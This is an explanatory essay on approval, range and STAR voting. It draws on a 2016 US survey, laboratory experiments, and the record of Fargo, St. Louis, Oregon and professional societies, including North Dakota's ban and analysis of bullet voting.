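Igersheim and colleagues tested four voting rules on the same respondents. They used the survey described earlier, in which range scores changed little when five candidates were added to the list. The polling company GfK contacted 4,181 members of its standing panel between 3 November and election day, and 2,367 completed the questionnaire. The researchers removed 20 people whose answers made no sense and weighted the rest by age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and region. The weights ranged from 0.40 to 2.29, so no respondent was weighted as heavily as the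 Le Pen voters in Strasbourg.

Each respondent cast a plurality vote, an approval vote, a range vote from 0 to 5 and a ranking of their top three, in random order. They also said how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, regardless of the candidate's chances. With only the four official nominees on the list, Hillary Clinton won under every rule. The table shows the leading candidates in the group that saw nine names.

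| Candidate | Plurality | Approval | Average range score | Instant-runoff, last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 | 33% |
| Donald Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 | 39% |
| Bernie Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 | 28% |
| Ted Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 | Eliminated |

Range voting elected Sanders by a clear margin. Approval voting produced a statistical tie between Clinton and Sanders. Under instant-runoff voting, Sanders dropped out third from last, most of his votes moved to Clinton, and she beat Trump by 54% to 46%.

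Sanders came third under plurality voting even when the researchers gave each person's vote to the candidate they honestly rated highest. Clinton won with 27.6%, followed by Trump with 25.2% and Sanders with 21.5%, so strategic voting doesn't account for Sanders's third place. Sanders had fewer devoted supporters than Clinton but far fewer determined opponents, much like Bayrou in France.

It is less clear whether instant-runoff voting made a mistake. According to the honest ratings, Sanders was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten Clinton by 54 to 46, but according to the same people's rankings, Clinton would have beaten Sanders by 51 to 49. Some may have rated the two candidates equally and then ranked the nominee first when they had to choose, but the survey can't confirm this.

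American respondents were much more likely than French ones to bullet vote, or approve only one candidate. 74% did so when shown four candidates and 49% when shown nine, while in France the share had never been much above a quarter. Igersheim and colleagues suspect this is because Americans are used to having only two serious candidates, and they note that two-thirds of Americans did not know who the Libertarian and Green nominees were. FairVote's prediction that approval voters would mostly bullet vote therefore fits the American results much better than the French ones. But the other half of the nine-candidate ballots were enough to lift Sanders from 11 points behind Clinton to level with her.

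Voters exaggerated a little on the range ballots. Scores between 1 and 4 made up 48% of the total, and the pattern closely resembled the honest ratings. People tended to raise second choices from their own side. Those who honestly gave Clinton a 5 and Sanders less than 5 raised Sanders by an average of 0.65 points on the range ballot, compared with 0.50 among everyone who had honestly rated Sanders below 5. The wording may explain part of the general rise, because the range question described its scale as going from "worse" to "better", while the honest-rating question asked how much people wanted each candidate elected.

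About 3.6% of respondents seemed to have scored the range question backwards, giving a 1 to their favourite. The researchers reversed these scores, which election officials could not do.

A hypothetical ballot can show how different rules treat the opinions people hold at one moment, but not who would have become president. Sanders had already lost the Democratic primary, so his opponents had little reason to attack him during the autumn, and his rating might have fallen if he had been a real candidate. The survey also counted votes nationally and ignored the Electoral College. Its sample leaned towards Clinton, who led Trump by 7 points in the survey's four-candidate plurality vote but by only 2 in the actual popular vote. A bias of that size would not explain Sanders's lead over her on the range ballots.

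The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed the survey, and one of its staff was among the authors, who conclude that the United States would do well to adopt approval or range voting. But respondents favoured plurality when asked how likely they would be to vote under each rule.

### Elections for money in the laboratory

Participants in the French experiments and the American survey could not change who took office, so they lost nothing by voting sincerely. Laboratory experiments give people a stake by paying them according to who wins, though the candidates are usually just names or colours.

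Myerson and Weber tested their theory of self-confirming expectations this way with Robert Forsythe and Thomas Rietz. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993), they divided 14 voters in a plurality election into three groups. Four voters earned most if the first candidate won, four earned most if the second won, and all eight earned least if the third won. The other six preferred the third candidate. If everyone voted for their favourite, the majority would split its votes and the third candidate would win with six.

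Opinion polls before each election made the third candidate win less often, because the majority could see which of its two candidates to unite behind. Holding a series of elections with the same voters also helped, because they could use earlier results to decide whom to support. Some of the cues they used were arbitrary, and the majority's winner was usually whichever of its two candidates came first on the ballot.

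The same four researchers compared plurality voting with approval voting and Borda's points system in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996). Plurality contests usually narrowed to two candidates, as Duverger's law predicts, while approval voting often produced close three-way races. The candidate whom the majority liked least still won occasionally under every rule. This result illustrates the Burr dilemma with real money at stake, and it suggests that approval voting makes it easier for a divided majority to avoid defeat but does not guarantee that it will. By the end of a series, most ballots were consistent with a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium differed between groups of voters.

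Karine Van der Straeten, Jean-François Laslier and colleagues tested four voting rules in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2010). They gave each participant a position on a line and paid them more the closer the winner was to it. Strategic theory predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly under two-round voting, where people used rules of thumb. Under instant-runoff voting, people mostly voted sincerely. The researchers concluded that people vote strategically as long as the calculation is not too hard.

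If that is right, the French range ballots probably understate how much people would exaggerate their scores in a binding election. Giving a 10 to one frontrunner and a 0 to the other takes no more calculation than a strategic approval vote. The volunteers in Hérouville had never seen a range election, and no party had told them how to vote in one. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the rule, because parties and the media would explain how to vote most effectively.

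## Where have approval or score ballots decided real elections?

No government appears to elect an individual official by adding up scores on a full scale. Latvia comes close. Its voters choose a party's list for parliament and can then mark each name with a plus, cross it out or leave it unmarked. These marks help decide which candidates take the party's seats. A few small parties, including the Greens in Utah and the Pirate Party in Germany, have used range voting internally.

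Most of the evidence from binding elections comes from approval voting, the form of range voting with only two scores. Two American cities have adopted it: Fargo, North Dakota, in 2018 and St. Louis, Missouri, in 2020.

### Fargo

Fargo's voters elect a mayor and four commissioners citywide, usually filling two commission seats at a time. Crowded races used to produce winners with small shares of the vote. According to Electowiki's *Fargo, North Dakota*, a candidate won a six-way race for a single seat in 2015 with 22% of the vote. MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) reports that two commissioners won in 2016 with 15% and 16%. In response, a local group called Reform Fargo campaigned for approval voting, and more than 63% of voters supported it in 2018.

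The table compares Fargo's elections under approval voting with those of June 2026, after the city had returned to plurality voting. The approval voting figures come from three pages on approval.vote, a website run by Felix Sargent: *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024). The 2026 figures come from Vote FMWF's *North Dakota Election Results*. In the 2026 commission race, each voter could choose two candidates because there were two seats to fill.

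| Election | Rule | Candidates | Votes per ballot | Winners' share of ballots | Winners' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, two commissioners | Approval | 7 | 2.3 | 55.3%, 52.6% | 24%, 23% |
| 2022, mayor | Approval | 7 | 1.6 | 64.6% | 41% |
| 2024, two commissioners | Approval | 7 | 2.2 | 46.3%, 44.5% | 21%, 20% |
| 2026, mayor | Plurality | 5 | 1 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 2026, two commissioners | Plurality | 8 | about 1.75 | about 31%, 30% | 17.6%, 17.2% |

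(For the 2026 commission race, the number of votes for mayor stands in for the number of ballots.)

Fargo also elected two commissioners from a field of 15 in 2022. Voters approved an average of 3.1 candidates per ballot, according to Clelland (2023) in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*. Hamlin (2022) acknowledges in *Fargo’s Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* that neither winner reached 50% approval.

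The last two columns matter because people often compare a share of votes with a share of ballots. Gall (2025), in *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, credits approval voting with raising the winners' support from about 17% in 2018 to about 45% in 2024. But the 17% is almost certainly a share of all votes, in a race where each voter could cast two, while the 45% is a share of ballots. The 2024 winners received only 21% and 20% of all votes.

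On ballots alone, the 2024 winners still did better than the 2026 winners, with about 45% against about 30%. This doesn't show that they were more popular, because most candidates get more marks when voters can mark more names. A winner's share will therefore usually rise even if the same person would have won anyway.

Plurality voting would probably have produced the same winner in the 2022 mayoral race. Tim Mahoney, the sitting mayor, won with twice as many approvals as his nearest rival. Hamlin, who co-founded the Center for Election Science, argues that approval voting was still useful because it showed how much support the losers had. The runner-up had approvals from 32% of voters and the next candidate from 25%.

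Hamlin also cites Jed Limke, the founder of Reform Fargo, who noticed canvassers handing out information about more than one candidate for the same office. Candidates who can share supporters have less reason to attack each other, but one campaigner's impression is weak evidence that this happened.

### North Dakota's ban

State legislators disliked approval voting from early on. In 2023, Republican representative Ben Koppelman sponsored a bill to ban it. He told MPR News that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. Supporters describe a similar effect as broader appeal. Koppelman also argued that people across the state should have the same right to pick one candidate. Republican governor Doug Burgum vetoed the bill, calling it "an egregious example of state overreach".

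Koppelman tried again in 2025, and Burgum's successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the new bill on 16 April. Armstrong said the state needed a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience", as quoted in The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025).

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) forbids approval voting and ranked choice voting in elections and nominations for any local, state or federal office. It also voids any conflicting city or county ordinance, even one adopted under a home rule charter. The House passed the bill 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8. No place in the state used ranked choice voting, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025), so the ban immediately affected only Fargo. The bill's definitions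 do not mention STAR voting or range voting with a longer scale.

Fargo held its first election after the ban on 9 June 2026. Josh Boschee won the five-candidate race for mayor with 10,103 votes, ahead of Michelle Turnberg with 5,981 and Denise Kolpack with 3,287. Before the vote, the political scientist Andrew Eggers had warned in MPR News that somebody with little support could win with that many candidates, but that didn't happen. Boschee would have stayed ahead even if all of Kolpack's voters had switched to Turnberg, or all of Turnberg's to Kolpack, so no single candidate was a spoiler.

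The commission race was closer, with 511 votes between the second winner and the runner-up. In October, voters kept the commission's five citywide seats instead of switching to wards, according to High Plains Reader's *Fargo voters reject switch to ward-based council governance* (2026). Fargo will therefore keep filling these seats in citywide plurality races unless the state changes the law.

### St. Louis

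St. Louis uses approval voting to choose two finalists. All candidates appear on one primary ballot in March without party labels, and voters approve as many as they like. The two with the most approvals advance to a general election in April, where each voter chooses one.

St. Louis previously held a plurality primary in each party, and because the city is heavily Democratic, the Democratic primary usually decided the election. Lyda Krewson won it in 2017 with 32%. MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* recounts that Krewson, who is white, faced several prominent Black candidates. Reformers saw her win as the result of a split vote. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition D, which created the present system.

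The table shows the two mayoral primaries since then, from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) and approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025).

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57.0% | 33.2% |
| Cara Spencer | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Lewis Reed | 38.6% | Did not run |
| Michael Butler | Did not run | 24.9% |
| Andrew Jones | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Approvals per ballot | 1.6 | 1.4 |
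| Voters who approved only one | At least 44% | 67.2% |

Tishaura Jones won the 2021 general election by 52% to 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. Spencer won the 2025 rematch by 64% to 36% (Renaud 2025, *Mayoral vote margins by precinct*).

The 44% for 2021 is a minimum. Voters cast 25,090 more approvals than ballots, so at most 25,090 people, or 56%, approved more than one candidate. If some of them approved three or four, the true share of bullet votes was higher.

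In 2025, for which ballot records give exact shares, the frontrunners' supporters were the most likely to bullet vote, much as theory predicts. Of the voters who approved Spencer, 61% approved nobody else, as did 58% of those who approved Tishaura Jones. The shares were only 16% for Butler and 17% for Andrew Jones, who both finished well behind. Most of Butler's and Andrew Jones's voters also approved Spencer. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because some of Butler's approvals came from people whose favourite was Spencer.

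Bullet voting was even more common in races with fewer candidates. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) reports that 79.8% of voters approved only one of the three candidates. In two ward races with three candidates, voters approved an average of 1.3 and 1.1 candidates.

The day after the 2021 primary, the Center for Election Science said that approval voting had "functioned just as it was supposed to". Its press release, *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election* (2021), contrasts the finalists' 57% and 46% with earlier winners' shares of less than 33%. Like the Fargo comparison, this one compares approvals with single votes. Proposition D also removed party labels and added a general election between the primary's top two candidates. A plurality primary with those two changes would also have guaranteed the mayor a majority in April.

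The system has lasted longer in St. Louis than in Fargo. St. Louis aldermen considered repealing it in 2022, but 69% of voters chose to protect it, according to The Center for Election Science. In February 2026 the aldermen voted 11 to 4 to ask voters to extend the system, already used in regular city elections, to special elections for aldermanic seats, as recorded in the City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 54 Votes In Session 2025-2026* (2026).

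### STAR voting in Oregon

Voters score candidates from 0 to 5 under STAR voting, so a public STAR election would provide better evidence about range ballots than an approval election. No government appears to have held a STAR election. Voters in Oregon, where the idea began, have rejected it in every public vote so far.

In 2018, 47.6% of voters in Lane County, Oregon, supported a measure to adopt STAR voting, which uses score ballots and an automatic runoff between the two highest-scoring candidates. The measure won 54% in the city of Eugene, so campaigners concentrated there. In 2020 the city council split 4 to 4 on whether to hold a vote, and the mayor broke the tie against it. A measure reached the ballot in May 2024, and Eugene's voters rejected it by nearly two to one. That November the small city of Oakridge rejected a proposal to try STAR voting for three elections, with 46% in favour.

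Parties have been more willing to use STAR voting. The Democrats in Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, adopted it for internal elections in 2019. The Independent Party of Oregon used it for its 2020 primary, and the state's Democrats used it that year to choose convention delegates. These elections show that officials can run a STAR count, but they provide little evidence of how people would score candidates when parties compete for office and tell their supporters how to vote.

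### Societies and universities

Professional societies tried approval voting long before any city did. The Institute of Management Sciences compared it with plurality voting in its 1985 annual election. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* describes this comparison as the first major experiment of its kind. Brams and Fishburn report that four scientific and engineering societies, with several hundred thousand members in total, first used approval voting in 1987 and 1988.

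The largest of these, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, dropped approval voting in 2002. Its executive director said that few members were using it (most were already voting for just one candidate) and that it no longer seemed necessary.

Alumni and students at Dartmouth College both used approval voting and later dropped it. The alumni used it to elect trustees, and several outsiders who got on the ballot by petition beat the official nominees. In 2009 the alumni voted 82% to 18% to replace it. The students adopted it for electing their student president in 2011 and went back to plurality voting before the 2017 election. Critics often cite the student elections of 2014 and 2016, in which more than 80% of voters approved only one candidate and fewer than 40% approved the winner.

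### Does bullet voting defeat the purpose?

The figures from St. Louis and Dartmouth fit FairVote's prediction that most people will approve only their favourite. They are also much closer to the figures from the 2016 American survey than to those from the French trials.

But a bullet vote can be sincere. Suppose voters in a three-way race approve every candidate they value above their average for the field. If a voter values their favourite at 10, their last choice at 0 and the middle candidate at u, the average is (10 + u)/3, so they approve the middle candidate only if u is more than 5. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, half of all voters will sincerely approve only one candidate.

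The 80% in the St. Louis comptroller's race is well above that half. We can't tell from the ballots how much of the difference is due to strategy. Some of it may be due to voters not knowing the candidates, since people seldom approve someone they have never heard of.

In another reply, published by the Colorado Secretary of State, advocates concede that bullet voting sometimes makes sense but argue that supporters of minor parties would have nothing to lose by also approving a major candidate. A high overall rate of bullet voting doesn't contradict this if most of the bullet votes go to major candidates. In the 2025 mayoral primary in St. Louis, more than 90% of them went to Spencer or Tishaura Jones.

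Bullet voting does more damage when the best compromise is many people's second choice. Clelland used the ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election to estimate whether approval voting would have elected Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, instead of Mary Peltola. Begich had 53,810 first choices and 81,456 second choices, and Peltola had 75,799 and 19,119. If a share x of those who ranked a second choice had approved that candidate too, Begich would have won only if

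53,810 + 81,456x > 75,799 + 19,119x,

which means that x had to be more than about 35%.

Clelland puts the threshold at about 1.36 approvals per ballot. That figure seems to leave out the 30% of voters who ranked only one candidate, and including them lowers it to about 1.25. The comptroller's race in St. Louis, which also had three candidates, averaged 1.23. At that rate, Peltola would have beaten Begich by roughly 1,500 votes. The model assumes that every group of voters approves second choices at the same rate, which Clelland calls unrealistic, and a partisan statewide race may differ from a city primary. Still, approval voting could plausibly have elected either candidate, depending on whether a few percent more voters approved a second choice.

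### Would plurality voting have chosen the same people?

For one race in these cities, the ballots are nearly enough to tell whether approval voting changed who came first. In the 2025 primary in St. Louis, about 14,600 people approved only Spencer, and none of the other three candidates had more than 11,612 approvals in total. If everyone had instead named one of the candidates they approved, Spencer would have come first whichever they chose, so approval voting made the lead look larger without changing who had it.

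The 2021 primary is harder to judge. Spencer won the second spot on the general election ballot with 46% approval to Reed's 39%. Both had many supporters who also approved someone else, and the published totals don't show whom these voters liked best. Under plurality voting, Reed might have advanced instead, or enough of Spencer's supporters might have chosen her to keep her in second place.

Even complete approval ballots would leave some doubt, because the rule can change who runs and how people vote. Hamlin suggests that candidates entered the crowded Fargo races of 2022 because they no longer feared splitting the vote. But eight people ran for two commission seats in 2026 after the ban, compared with seven in 2020 and 2024. Both cities held only a few of these elections, all nonpartisan and focused on local issues, and much of the commentary comes from groups that campaigned for or against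 the rule. In 1985 the Institute of Management Sciences asked its voters to fill in a plurality ballot as well, but neither city did this.
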